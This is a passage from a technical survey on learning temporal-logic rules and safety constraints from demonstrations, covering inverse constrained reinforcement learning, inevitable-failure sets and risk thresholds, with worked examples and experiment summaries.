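A robot arm moves through continuous space, so the search may have to find the relevant regions as well as the rule about them. Chou and colleagues' method takes successful demonstrations, a model of how the robot moves, the number of regions and the kind of cost the demonstrator wanted to keep low. It also needs a number δ such that the demonstrator's cost is at most 1 + δ times the lowest possible.

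An optimisation program finds the shortest formula that the demonstrations satisfy, along with regions that make the demonstrations locally optimal. A planner then searches for a path that satisfies this formula at a cost below the demonstrator's cost divided by 1 + δ. If it finds one, the formula must be missing a requirement, because a demonstrator within the limit would not have exceeded the lowest possible cost by that much. The lower-cost path goes into the data as an unacceptable example, and the program generates another formula. The search ends when the planner can find no path below the cost threshold.

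With δ = 0.7, for instance, a demonstration with a cost of 17 rules out any formula that some path satisfies at a cost below 10. Like Demonstration Informed Specification Search, this method generates its own bad examples. But it treats them as certain to be bad, so it can reject the true formula if δ is too small.

In one test, a simulated robot had to fetch a mug, go to a coffee machine and then go to a goal. A demonstration on one map didn't reveal that the robot had to visit the coffee machine before the goal, because the most efficient route passed them in that order anyway. On a second map the robot had to double back to follow the order, and the two demonstrations together were enough to recover the full rule.

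Another test used two human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, of an arm with seven joints preparing a drink. The arm had to press the button on a tap, pick up a cup and take it to a customer without tilting it too far. The search took three rounds of 30 minutes:

- The first formula let the arm visit the tap and the cup in either order and restricted its tilt only on reaching the customer.
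- The second restricted the tilt from the moment the arm picked up the cup.
- The third also put the tap before the cup, which made it correct.

The search also ignored two irrelevant regions, one of which both demonstrations had passed through.

For a simulated quadrotor inspecting a building, the method also assumed that a demonstrator doesn't incur extra cost to visit or avoid a region unless the task requires it. This let it skip the loop. From four demonstrations, it recovered the three regions to visit, the building to avoid and the weights in the cost function in 44 minutes. With only one demonstration, it mistook one of the regions to visit for the building.

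Chou and colleagues prove that their loop returns the shortest consistent formula if the demonstrations are locally optimal, the true formula is among the candidates, and the planner always finds a path with a lower objective value when one exists. The planner they used for complex robots doesn't always find such a path, so the search can stop at a formula that is too loose.

### Adding an explanation in words

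Demonstrators can often say roughly what they are doing, even if they can't write it as a formula. *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) presents Janaka, a tool that uses such explanations to narrow the search. A language model generates five formulas from the traces and the explanation. If none fits the traces well enough, the tool removes random parts of the best ones, and a constraint solver fills the gaps to maximise the fit.

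In one case the explanation was that users who log in stay logged in until they log out or their session expires. The language model, ChatGPT 4.0, wrote a formula that was correct except that it began with "eventually" instead of "always", which made it nearly worthless because a single moment at which nobody logs in satisfies it. The solver replaced "eventually" with "always", but it also strengthened another part of the formula, so the result still differed from the true rule. The new formula still fit much better, and human graders raised their mark from 0.75 to 4.25 out of 5.

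The researchers tested the tool on 17 formulas. They generated traces from each one and described it in English. By their own judgement, the final formula expressed the intended rule in 16 cases, and the repairs improved on the language model's proposals in 12. The language model produced nothing useful without the explanations, and the solver found nothing useful in the time available without the language model. In the published examples, repairs took between 5 seconds and 48 minutes.

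These results are probably better than the tool would achieve in practice, because the researchers could see the correct formulas when they wrote the explanations. The repairs can also make a rule worse. For a rule about a home security system, the fit rose from 1.7 to 5.0 while the graders' mark fell from 3.75 to 2.5. The fit measures agreement with the traces and does not account for what the demonstrator could have done instead.

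Language models have improved a lot since 2024, so their first proposals should now need fewer repairs. It would still be sensible to use them only to generate candidate rules, and to score those rules with a proper model of the demonstrator.

### When the recording may be wrong

The July 2026 method of Fahim and colleagues requires a formula to fit only one plausible version of each recorded trace. A version is plausible if it has the same length as the recorded trace and differs from it in at most k yes-or-no entries, a count called the Hamming distance. The user sets k and the share of traces that the formula may fail to explain. An optimisation program then chooses the formula and the corrected traces together.

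The number of versions grows quickly with k. A 15-step trace with four colour labels has 60 entries, so it has 61 versions with at most one error and 523,686 with at most four. The method is therefore practical only if errors are rare or the traces are short.

The tests used ten sets of labelled traces, with errors in a single variable over one to four steps. The method never recovered the true formula, but its formulas were often closer to it than those of an existing program that assumes correct recordings. It was also slower, taking up to 73 seconds, while a modified version of that program took at most 6.

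Four of the ten sets concerned an air conditioner that had to be on one step after a room was both hot and occupied. In three of them, the method learned that whenever the air conditioner is on, the room is occupied. The learned rule leaves out the temperature and reverses the direction of the required one, so an air conditioner that never turns on would satisfy it.

More worrying for safety, when the true rule was that something must never happen, the method learned only that it must not happen at the first step. The search favours short formulas and may leave some traces unexplained (14% to 25% in these tests), so it can drop "always" if few of the bad examples depend on it. Anyone using the method to infer a ban should require the formula to begin with "always".

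### Which search to use

If a short grammar covers the plausible rules, the observer should score every candidate. This takes minutes for a thousand rules, works with any prior, and shows how close the runners-up are. Lattice search is worthwhile if the observer is willing to do without a length penalty and either random rates are slow to compute or the same diagram will serve for many maps. It is less attractive for very large classes, because the number of pairs to test for implication grows with the square of the number of rules.

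Decision diagrams can speed up any of these searches in a small discrete world. In a windy world, the observer needs decision diagrams, or something similar, to compute likelihoods under maximum causal entropy.

Demonstration Informed Specification Search is the natural choice when nobody knows which past events the rule depends on. The evidence for it comes from two experiments on one small grid, so the observer should first test it on demonstrations generated from a known rule of similar complexity. For robot arms, drones and other continuous systems, the method of Chou and colleagues is more suitable, as long as someone can estimate how far the demonstrations were from optimal.

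An observer with many traces reliably labelled as good or bad can use a faster kind of search that doesn't model the demonstrator. Scarlet, a tool by Raha and colleagues, builds formulas that put events in a fixed order and combines them with "and" and "or". It keeps the shortest formula found so far that separates the good traces from the bad, so it can usually return something even if it runs out of time. A variant allows a set share of the labels to be wrong. But Scarlet doesn't use "until", so it can't directly express the drying rule. A learner that can ask the demonstrator questions can avoid much of the searching.

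Whichever search the observer uses, she can easily check whether it caused a poor result by writing down a rule she finds more plausible and scoring it by hand. If the rule scores higher than the result, the search missed it and needs more time or a better method. If it scores lower, more searching won't help, and she should look for the problem in the demonstrations, the vocabulary, the prior or the model of the demonstrator.

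## Recovering forbidden states and actions

When the rule only bans certain states or actions, the observer can skip most of the search through formulas. If she knows the demonstrator's reward, she can look for detours like the robot's long path to the charger. In a cartoon from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a lion sits on the shorter of two bridges to a goal, so the expert takes the longer one. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there takes the shorter bridge.

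The observer can't tell from the expert's detour which part of the bridge to avoid. Suppose the better route crosses five tiles, and other demonstrations have crossed two of them. At least one of the other three must be off limits, but seven different combinations of bans are possible. The usual convention, according to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is to look for the smallest set of bans that best explains the demonstrations. Here, banning any one of the three tiles gives an equally small set, so the observer still needs a way to rank them.

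### Adding one ban at a time

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank bans with the plain maximum entropy model. If C is a set of forbidden state-action pairs and R(ξ) is the total reward of a trace, then

Pr(ξ | C) = e^(β·R(ξ)) / Z(C), if ξ avoids everything in C, and 0 otherwise

where Z(C) is the sum of e^(β·R) over all the traces that C permits. A ban leaves the numerator alone but shrinks Z. If an unconstrained agent would break the ban with probability p, Z falls to 1 − p of its former value, and every remaining trace becomes 1/(1 − p) times as probable. For n demonstrations that all respect the ban, the likelihood therefore grows by a factor of

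(1 / (1 − p))ⁿ

Ten demonstrations are 35 times as probable under a ban with p = 0.3 as without it, but only 1.2 times as probable under a ban with p = 0.02, so they provide very little evidence for the second ban.

This is the information gain from the section on scoring, except that the baseline agent pursues the known goal without any bans instead of moving at random. A rule that any such agent would satisfy anyway has zero information gain.

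Every extra ban that the demonstrations respect raises the likelihood, if only slightly. Without a limit, the best-scoring answer is to forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry consider penalising large sets, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. They build the set up greedily instead:

1. Work out how an agent would behave under the bans found so far. At the start there are none.
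2. For each state, action and labelled feature, compute the share of that agent's traces that include it at least once.
3. Discard any that appear in a demonstration, and ban the one with the largest share.
4. Repeat until the next ban would improve the fit by less than a threshold.

Step 2 counts traces, not visits, because a trace that crosses a forbidden tile ten times is no more forbidden than one that crosses it once. The greedy choice can miss the best combination of bans, but after i bans it has ruled out at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best i bans would have ruled out. This bound is 75% for two bans and never less than 63%.

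The greedy method adds a ban only if it reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the demonstrations and the model's predictions by at least 0.1. When every demonstration respects the new ban, the reduction is exactly ln(1/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the current model gives to the behaviour the ban rules out. With natural logarithms, p must therefore be at least 9.5%, however many demonstrations there are. The method would reject a ban with p = 0.05 even after a thousand demonstrations, which would provide 51 nats of evidence for it. A penalty for description length adapts better to the number of demonstrations. Choosing one of 90 possible bans takes 4.5 nats, so p would have to exceed 0.36 with ten demonstrations but only 0.044 with a hundred.

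In a nine-by-nine gridworld with 100 demonstrations, the method recovered bans on a feature, an action and some states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and agents almost never made that move even when it was allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the method chose bans that fitted the demonstrations closely, but many of those bans were false.

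The second test used recordings of 16 volunteers who walked across a room around an obstacle on the floor. To calibrate the model, Scobee and Sastry first recorded people crossing the empty room and inferred a reward from those walks. The method then detected an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it marked only some of the cells the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three free cells.

Adding one ban at a time predictably misses some cells. If every short route passes through cells A and B, banning A already rules out all those routes. Banning B as well improves nothing, so the search stops without adding it. The inferred bans predict how people will cross this room from this starting point, but a robot that starts somewhere else might drive into B.

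The method also relies on perfect demonstrations, since a single recorded visit to a tile permanently removes it from the candidates. The likelihood comes from the plain maximum entropy model, so it is exact only in a world without wind.

### Reading a boundary from an optimal path

A drone's position varies continuously, so the observer cannot test every position one by one, as she could with tiles. If she knows the general shape of the forbidden region, such as a circle of unknown radius, she can write down the conditions that an optimal path must meet and solve them for the unknown value.

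Suppose the demonstrator chooses states xₜ and actions uₜ to maximise total reward r. The dynamics xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) limit the choice, and so does a constraint c_θ(xₜ, uₜ) ≤ 0 with unknown parameters θ. The Lagrangian combines all three:

L = −Σ r(xₜ, uₜ) + Σ νₜ · (xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, uₜ)) + Σ λₜ · c_θ(xₜ, uₜ)

Under mild technical conditions, an optimal path satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for some values of the multipliers λ and ν:

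- c_θ(xₜ, uₜ) ≤ 0, so the path respects the constraint.
- λₜ ≥ 0, so the constraint can only push the path back into the permitted region.
- λₜ · c_θ(xₜ, uₜ) = 0, so the constraint pushes only where the path touches the boundary.
- The gradient of L with respect to the states and actions is zero, so all the pushes balance.

The observer knows the path and solves for θ and the multipliers, whereas ordinary planning starts with a known θ and solves for the path.

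For example, a robot on a line loses (x − 10)² in reward for stopping at x, and may not go beyond an unknown point θ. It stops at 7. The gradient condition is 2(7 − 10) + λ = 0, which gives λ = 6. Because λ is positive, the robot must be at the boundary, so the observer can infer from one demonstration that θ = 7. If the robot had stopped at 10, λ would be zero, and the observer would know only that θ is at least 10. But if the robot's true reward were highest at 7 and the observer had wrongly assumed it was highest at 10, the observer would still infer a boundary at 7, with the same apparent precision.

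*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) allows for imperfect paths, as Chou and colleagues do, by looking for the constraints that bring the conditions closest to holding. The third condition requires that, at every time step, either the path touches the boundary or the multiplier is zero. Standard software can handle these either-or choices as a mixed-integer program if θ has few components.

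Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) tested the method in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* on four simulated robots. For each robot, they used one expert trajectory to learn the dynamics and infer one unknown number in the constraint. For a quadcopter flying around a sphere with a known centre, they recovered the squared radius of 64 exactly. For a swimming robot, they estimated 0.0484 when the true value was 0.04. The other two robots had to stay above a position of −3, and the estimates were −2.98 for a running robot called HalfCheetah and −2.05 for a four-legged one called Ant. The error for Ant was probably due to a demonstration that was further from optimal, and it would make the robot too cautious. An earlier method with the same choice of constraints put Ant's limit at −3.99, which would allow the robot to go nearly one unit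 into the forbidden region.

### Training a constraint and a policy in turns

Often nobody knows even the shape of the forbidden region. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Anwar and colleagues replace the list of bans with a neural network, ζ(s, a), whose output is close to 1 for permitted state-action pairs and close to 0 for forbidden ones. Training alternates between two steps:

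1. Train a policy in a simulator to earn as much reward as possible while avoiding the pairs that the network currently forbids.
2. Adjust the network to permit what the demonstrators did and forbid what the policy did.

With the lion, the first policy takes the shorter bridge. The demonstrators never do, so the second step lowers ζ there. The next policy has to find another route, and if it picks the longer bridge, it matches the demonstrations and the network stops changing. The second step follows the gradient of the same likelihood that Scobee and Sastry use:

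∇ log likelihood = average of ∇ log ζ over demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ over the policy's traces

The two averages cancel where the policy and the demonstrators behave alike. An extra term pulls ζ towards 1 so that the network forbids as little as possible.

Training a new policy after every adjustment to ζ would take too long, so Malik and colleagues reuse traces from the last policy for several adjustments. They weight the traces by how much ζ has changed, and train a new policy once the change becomes too large. In their tests, both the weighting and this limit on reuse were important.

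The first test was a racetrack on which an agent earned 3 points for each golden tile it drove onto. An ordinary agent stepped back and forth on one tile. An agent that had learned constraints from an expert who drove laps did the same as the expert. The method also reached expert-level performance on HalfCheetah and Ant, which had to stay out of a region behind them even though moving backwards was easier, but so did a simpler method adapted from imitation learning.

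The methods differed in reward when Malik and colleagues transferred the constraints learned from Ant to two other robots, one of them an Ant with two disabled legs. All three methods kept the new robots out of the forbidden region, so counting violations alone would not have distinguished them. Only the constraint from Malik and colleagues' own method let the robots perform at expert level. Robots with constraints from the two simpler methods earned less reward than robots that ignored the rule, presumably because those constraints forbade far too much.

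To transfer the constraint to the other robot, a point that moves in a plane, the researchers trained it on Ant's position alone, since the two robots have nothing else in common. This was necessary, but it also limited the network to rules about position, which was the kind of rule it had to find. An observer who doesn't know what kind of rule she is looking for can't narrow the search this way.

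### Learning a penalty instead

This loop contains three nested problems. The policy maximises reward minus λ times the learned cost, an outer step adjusts the weight λ until the policy obeys the constraint, and a further step adjusts the cost itself. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the middle step is often redundant. If the network can represent a cost c, it can usually represent 5c, so it can learn the product λc directly. The problem then becomes inverse reinforcement learning in which the network learns a correction to the known reward.

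They compared the two approaches on five simulated robots, with five training runs each. Their basic version of reward inference broke the constraints less often than the three-level method on most measures. An improved version, which among other changes pulled the learned cost towards zero on demonstrated behaviour, also earned significantly more reward before its first violation. On HalfCheetah, both approaches almost never broke the constraint, even when 80% of the demonstrations broke it.

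The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two methods trained their policies with different algorithms. When the researchers gave the three-level method the algorithm their own method used, it did worse than with its original one. They conclude only that reward inference can be competitive, and their results varied a lot between runs.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, agree that learning a correction to the reward is easier. Their upper bound on the number of samples it needs is smaller by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. Comparing upper bounds doesn't prove that the actual requirements differ this much. But they also show that the correction can become unsafe in a new environment.

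In their example, an unsafe path earns a reward of 2 and a safe path earns 1, but the expert takes the safe path. A correction of −1.5 on the unsafe path explains this choice, because it lowers that path's reward to 0.5. In a new environment, the unsafe path earns 2.5 and the safe path 0.5. The same correction lowers the unsafe path's reward only to 1, so an agent maximizing reward would take it, whereas a ban would still have prevented this. As in the lava problem at the start of the report, the penalty was large enough only for the original environment.

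In four gridworlds, agents learned with a reward of 1 at the goal and then moved to a version with a reward of 2, 7 or 15 and twice as much randomness. Agents that used the old corrections broke the rules in the new worlds, while those that used learned constraints reached zero cost.

These results don't contradict those of Hugessen and colleagues, who recommend transferring the learned cost as a constraint and finding a new weight for it in each environment. The danger comes from reusing the old weight. But converting a correction into a ban works only if the correction is negative on forbidden behaviour and zero elsewhere. In the two-path example, a bonus of 1.5 on the safe path would explain the expert's choice equally well but leave nothing to ban. Hugessen and colleagues make that solution unlikely by discouraging negative costs and pulling the cost of demonstrated behaviour towards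 zero. Anyone who infers a safety rule through rewards should do the same.

### Demonstrators with different or unknown goals

All these methods require the demonstrator's goal to be known. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Lindner and colleagues that works when several demonstrators have different, unknown goals.

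It represents each policy by its expected totals for a list of features. Suppose one forklift driver spends four minutes of each shift near people and none at high speed, while another spends no time near people and six minutes at high speed. Their totals are (4, 0) and (0, 6). Both drivers are safe, and the unknown rule has the form

w₁ × (minutes near people) + w₂ × (minutes at high speed) ≤ limit

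If two policies satisfy this inequality, any weighted average of their totals also satisfies it. A robot with totals of (2, 3) is therefore safe whatever the weights and the limit are. The same holds for any number of such rules and drivers, so every policy whose totals lie inside the convex hull of the demonstrated totals is safe. The robot can then maximise its own reward within that set. Liu and colleagues classify this as a linear programming approach.

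The guarantee requires only safe drivers, accurate estimates of their totals and the right features. The drivers don't have to be efficient, because the method doesn't infer the reasons for their behaviour. If the real rule is never to drive fast near people, but time spent doing both at once isn't one of the features, a robot with totals of (2, 3) could break the rule for two minutes per shift. The set is also small when there are few demonstrations, so the method can't allow a robot with totals of (4, 6), even though it may be safe.

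If the observer does know the goals, a variety of them helps her to narrow down the bans. A demonstrator who only ever drives from north to south may leave most of a warehouse unvisited, and a ban on all of it would fit his behaviour. Someone who drives from east to west clears some of those tiles. Kim and colleagues turned this into a game in 2023. One player trains a policy πₖ for each of K tasks, maximising that task's reward within the current constraint. The other player then chooses the constraint that separates these policies from the demonstrators' policies πₖᴱ as sharply as possible, on average over the tasks:

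ĉ = arg max over c of (1/K) · Σₖ [J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c)]

Here J(π, c) is the expected total cost of a policy π. The constraint player also considers the policies from earlier rounds, so the policy player can't respond to a new constraint by returning to behaviour that an earlier one ruled out. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) applies the same game to barrier functions, which controllers use to keep a system inside a safe region.

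### Learning without unsafe data

In both the neural loop and the multi-task game, a policy has to try out forbidden behaviour before the learner can forbid it. In a simulator this is harmless, but many real systems have no good simulator. An earlier method called ICSDICE learns from fixed recordings, but it needs a second set from policies that may have broken the rule. The October 2026 method of Zhang and colleagues, Counterfactual KKT, learns the constraint from safe demonstrations alone and imagines the violations:

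1. Learn a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations.
2. Train a constraint network to make the demonstrations satisfy a simplified form of the KKT conditions.
3. Take a 24-step stretch of a demonstration, change its actions at random in 64 different ways, and use the learned dynamics to predict where each version would have led.
4. Keep the versions that would have earned more than the original, and train the network to forbid them.

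The fourth step uses the same argument as Chou and colleagues' search for temporal rules. A perfectly optimal demonstrator would have taken a better path if the rules allowed it, so a changed version that earns more must break a rule somewhere. The comparison has to include the value of the state at the end of the stretch. Otherwise, a car that speeds up towards a wall would look better than one that brakes, because the 24 steps ended before the crash.

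In practice, the dynamics and the values are estimates. The argument also shows only that at least one of the 24 steps is forbidden, while the training pushes up the average cost of all of them, so it raises the cost of some permitted states. Zhang and colleagues also had to approximate the KKT conditions, dropping the links between successive time steps because the full version was numerically unstable.

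They first tested the method in four mazes, measuring the overlap between the true and inferred forbidden regions as a share of their combined area. The overlap averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, which also had 7,000 recorded steps that might include violations. When they then planned routes around the inferred regions, the share of time spent in truly forbidden regions fell in every maze, for example from 17% to 4% in one and from 14% to 8% in another.

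The harder tests used five simulated walking and running robots. The results are averages over ten training runs:

| Robot | Forbidden | Violating steps per 1,000, ICSDICE | Violating steps per 1,000, Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed above 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Combined speed of four joints above 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot angle above 0.3 | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah | Position below −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
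| Walker | Forward speed above 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The biggest relative improvement was for Ant's speed limit. The robot earns reward for speed, so almost any change that raises its reward also breaks the limit. The method helped least on HalfCheetah, whose position responds to its actions only after a delay. Even after the improvement, HalfCheetah spent about one step in twenty in the forbidden region, so the result is useful progress on a benchmark but does not make the robot safe.

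In these tests, Zhang and colleagues learned the constraint from 50,000 expert steps. To match the earlier experiments, they then trained each policy on recordings that included another 200,000 steps of worse, sometimes unsafe behaviour, after removing the steps that the learned constraint forbade. The results therefore support the claim that the constraint can be learned without unsafe data, but they don't show how well a robot would do if no such data existed.

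The method also needs an accurate reward, especially accurate slopes, because the KKT conditions depend on how the reward changes from one state to the next. Replacing the true reward with a network trained to predict its values raised HalfCheetah's violations to 133.5 per 1,000 steps. Training the network to match the true slopes as well lowered them to 51.1. But that requires knowing the true slopes, so it doesn't help an observer who has to guess the reward.

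### States from which failure is inevitable

A driver who wants to avoid hitting a wall also avoids being ten metres from it at motorway speed, because the car could no longer stop in time. Demonstrations from good drivers therefore contain neither collisions nor the moments just before one, so an observer can't tell from the recordings which of the two the drivers set out to avoid.

Qadri and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. The failure set is the set of states in which the system has already failed. The backward reachable tube, a term from control engineering, is the set of all states from which failure is inevitable, including the failure set itself. A demonstrator who must avoid the failure set must also stay out of the rest of the tube, since every path from there leads to failure. The permitted policies, and therefore the best ones, are the same as for a demonstrator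 who must avoid the whole tube.

They then show what a learner recovers under ideal conditions. Suppose the constraint network has to distinguish states that an unconstrained agent visits from states that the demonstrators visit. The best possible network outputs

c(s) = ln(how often the unconstrained agent visits s / how often the demonstrators visit s)

This is infinite for states that the unconstrained agent sometimes visits but the demonstrators never do. If the demonstrators are varied enough to visit every state from which they can still avoid failure, the states where it is infinite are exactly the inevitable-failure set. With fewer demonstrations, the learned set also includes safe states that no demonstrator visited.

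The braking car shows how this set depends on the dynamics. A car travelling at speed v that can slow down by b metres per second every second needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. A collision is inevitable if the wall is closer than that:

| Speed | Dry road (b = 8 m/s²) | Wet road (b = 4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 m | 0 m |
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m |

The wall hasn't moved, but drivers on the wet road teach the learner to stay twice as far away from it.

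Suppose an engineer uses the constraint learned on the dry road as an alarm in a car on a wet road. At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, the alarm stays silent because the car could still stop on a dry road. On the wet road, the car hits the wall at 12.6 m/s even with full braking. A planner with the correct wet-road dynamics would predict that the car will enter the forbidden set unless it brakes in time, so it would start braking at 50 metres.

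In the other direction, the constraint is safe but stricter than necessary. A car on a dry road that obeys the wet-road constraint stays 50 metres away at 20 m/s when 25 metres would be enough. Qadri and colleagues show that carrying a constraint from a less agile system to a more agile one generally makes it too cautious. Carrying it from a moderately agile system to a less agile one can also make it too cautious, because the planner adds a new safety margin on top of the old one. In the braking example the two margins coincide, so the second adds no extra caution.

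They tested the theory on a simulated car that steered around a circular obstacle while subject to disturbances. One version of the car could change its speed and direction quickly, and the other only slowly. They used Kim and colleagues' game to learn a constraint for each version from about 200 demonstrations, then compared it with the inevitable-failure set that a standard solver computed from the car's dynamics. In both cases the learned set resembled the computed one. For the agile car, the learned set was almost the same as the obstacle, because a car that can turn away at the last moment can avoid a collision from almost anywhere outside the obstacle. Earlier research often used agile systems, which may be why people assumed that the learner was recovering the obstacle itself.

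To get closer to the actual failure set, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint under each of several dynamics and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) likewise relies on demonstrations under sufficiently different dynamics to infer rewards. But the overlap between the learned constraints is only as tight as the most agile system allows. Combining the wet and dry roads still leaves a forbidden zone of 25 metres at 20 m/s, and cutting it to 2.5 metres would require brakes ten times as strong as the dry car's.

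Another option is to describe forbidden states without including speed. If some drivers creep up to the wall, their recordings show that every position in front of it is allowed, so only the wall is learned as forbidden. This works only if the planner that uses the learned constraint knows how its own car brakes. An observer who knows the demonstrators' dynamics can also look for the smallest failure set that would produce the learned forbidden zone, although the demonstrations can't prove that the smallest set is the right one.

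The larger set is better for an alarm in the same car on the same road, because a warning is useless if it comes when the car reaches the wall. Anyone who stores a learned constraint should also record the brakes, the load and the road surface, because the numbers are wrong for any other combination.

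## Estimating how much risk the demonstrator accepted

Suppose the wind can push a robot into lava on every route to the charger. A demonstrator who goes anyway has accepted some risk, so an observer would be wrong to infer an absolute ban on entering lava. The observer therefore needs to estimate both which states the demonstrator is trying to avoid and how much risk of entering them she accepts.

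"How much risk" can mean at least four things. Suppose robot A takes ten steps beside lava, with a 1% chance of slipping in at each step. It usually climbs out after one step, but one time in five it gets stuck for ten. Robot B has a 3.2% chance of slipping in at each of its ten steps, but it always climbs out after one. Leaving aside the few runs with two slips, their risks are:

| Quantity | Robot A | Robot B |
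|---|---|---|
| Chance of entering lava at each step | 1% | 3.2% |
| Chance of entering lava at some point in a run | 10% | 28% |
| Average number of steps in lava per run | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Average number of steps in lava in the worst 5% of runs | 4.6 | 1 |

Robot B touches lava almost three times as often as robot A, but robot A has worse accidents, and a budget on average cost does not distinguish between them.

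The last row is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a random cost Z and a tail that contains a share α of the runs,

CVaR_α(Z) = min over r of [r + E[max(Z − r, 0)] / α]

For robot A, the best r is 1. Two runs in a hundred exceed it, by nine steps each, so CVaR is 1 + 0.02 × 9 / 0.05 = 4.6. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. Papers differ on whether α is the share of runs inside the tail or outside it. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both conventions within a few lines, so α = 0.1 means the worst 10% of runs in one formula and the worst 90% in another. Anyone who copies a risk level from a paper should check which convention the paper uses.

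Counting accidents is a poor way to estimate any of these quantities. If a demonstrator had an accident in 3% of runs, about one in twenty sets of 100 recordings would still contain none. A model of the world gives more information because it assigns a risk to every action the demonstrator took, whether or not anything went wrong.

Even with a perfect model, the demonstrator's choices can only put bounds on her risk tolerance. The largest risk she took is a lower bound, since she might have accepted a larger one. The smallest risk she turned down, when taking it would have served her goal, is an upper bound. The gap between the bounds depends on which risks she faced.

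### A threshold for each forbidden state

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend Scobee and Sastry's greedy search for bans to worlds with chance. Each forbidden state x gets a threshold ψ(x), and the demonstrator may take an action only if

Pr(next state is x | current state, action) ≤ ψ(x), for every forbidden x

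A threshold of 0 is an absolute ban, and a threshold of 1 permits everything.

To score a candidate constraint, the method compares the soft value V from maximum causal entropy with and without it. The ratio F = exp(V with the candidate − V without it) plays the same part as 1 − p did for bans in a world without wind: the smaller it is, the more probable the candidate makes the demonstrations. One could solve the whole planning problem again for every candidate, but McPherson and colleagues prove that a modified Bellman backup gives F directly. It starts from F = 1 at the end of the run and works backwards:

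Fₜ(x) = Σ over a of π₀(a | x) · Φ(a, x) · exp(Σ over x′ of δ(x, a, x′) · ln Fₜ₊₁(x′))

Here π₀ is the policy under the constraints found so far, and Φ(a, x) is 1 if the candidate permits action a in state x and 0 if it doesn't. A single backward pass computes F for all the candidates, so the wind doesn't increase the order of the computing time.

For example, suppose a robot heads for a ledge 60% of the time and, because of wind, reaches it in half of those attempts. Once there, it takes a risky shortcut 30% of the time. A candidate constraint forbids the shortcut, so F is 0.7 on the ledge. Heading for the ledge contributes exp(0.5 × ln 0.7) = 0.837, and going elsewhere contributes 1. At the start, F is 0.6 × 0.837 + 0.4 = 0.902. If no demonstration takes the shortcut, the constraint makes each one about 1.11 times as probable, and a set of twenty about 7.9 times as probable.

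That factor is an average over the wind. A run in which the robot reached the ledge and held back becomes 1.33 times as probable, while a run in which it headed for the ledge but ended up elsewhere becomes 0.93 times as probable. Over a hundred runs, the random effects of the wind mostly average out. With only five runs, it is better to compute the likelihood of each recording separately.

The observer still needs a value for each threshold. Lowering ψ(x) can only forbid more actions, and forbidding more actions never raises F. A single recording can still become less probable, as in the ledge example, but by the averaged score the best threshold is the lowest one that permits everything the demonstrator did:

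ψ(x) = max(highest probability of entering x at any demonstrated step, floor(x))

floor(x) = max over states y next to x of [min over a of δ(y, a, x)]

Without the floor, a very low threshold could forbid every action in some neighbouring state y, and a robot that reached y would have to break the rule. The floor keeps at least one action available in y, as far as x is concerned.

This rule treats the largest risk the demonstrator took as the largest she would accept. If she never had a reason to take a larger risk, the estimate will be too low. It can also be far too high, because a single mistake can set the maximum. Suppose she steers into a forbidden tile by mistake once in 500 steps, and steering into a tile succeeds 90% of the time. A set of 100 ten-step runs then has an 86% chance of including at least one such mistake, which would raise the threshold to 0.9 and leave almost no constraint.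 An observer with human data should allow for a small rate of mistakes instead of using the maximum.

### Two thresholds that explain the same recordings

McPherson and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated demonstrations in a gridworld. The agent could move in eight directions, and with probability 0.1 it moved in one of the seven it had not chosen. The first five constraints the method added were real, but the sixth, on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, was false. The method also missed real constraints outside that area.

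In this test, every true threshold and every candidate threshold was 0.25. The result therefore shows that the method can find which states are forbidden, but not how well it estimates the risk the demonstrator accepts.

That would have been hard to test on this grid. An agent that steers towards a neighbouring cell enters it with probability 0.9. An agent that steers anywhere else slips into that cell with probability 0.1/7, or about 0.014. Away from the edges of the map, no action carries a risk between these two values. Thresholds of 0.014, 0.25 and 0.8 therefore permit the same actions and fit any set of demonstrations on this grid equally well.

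The difference matters when the robot moves to a new building. Suppose the building has a slippery floor where each step carries a 20% chance of sliding into a forbidden cell. The robot may not cross that floor under a threshold of 0.014, but it may under a threshold of 0.25, and ten such steps give an 89% chance of at least one slide.

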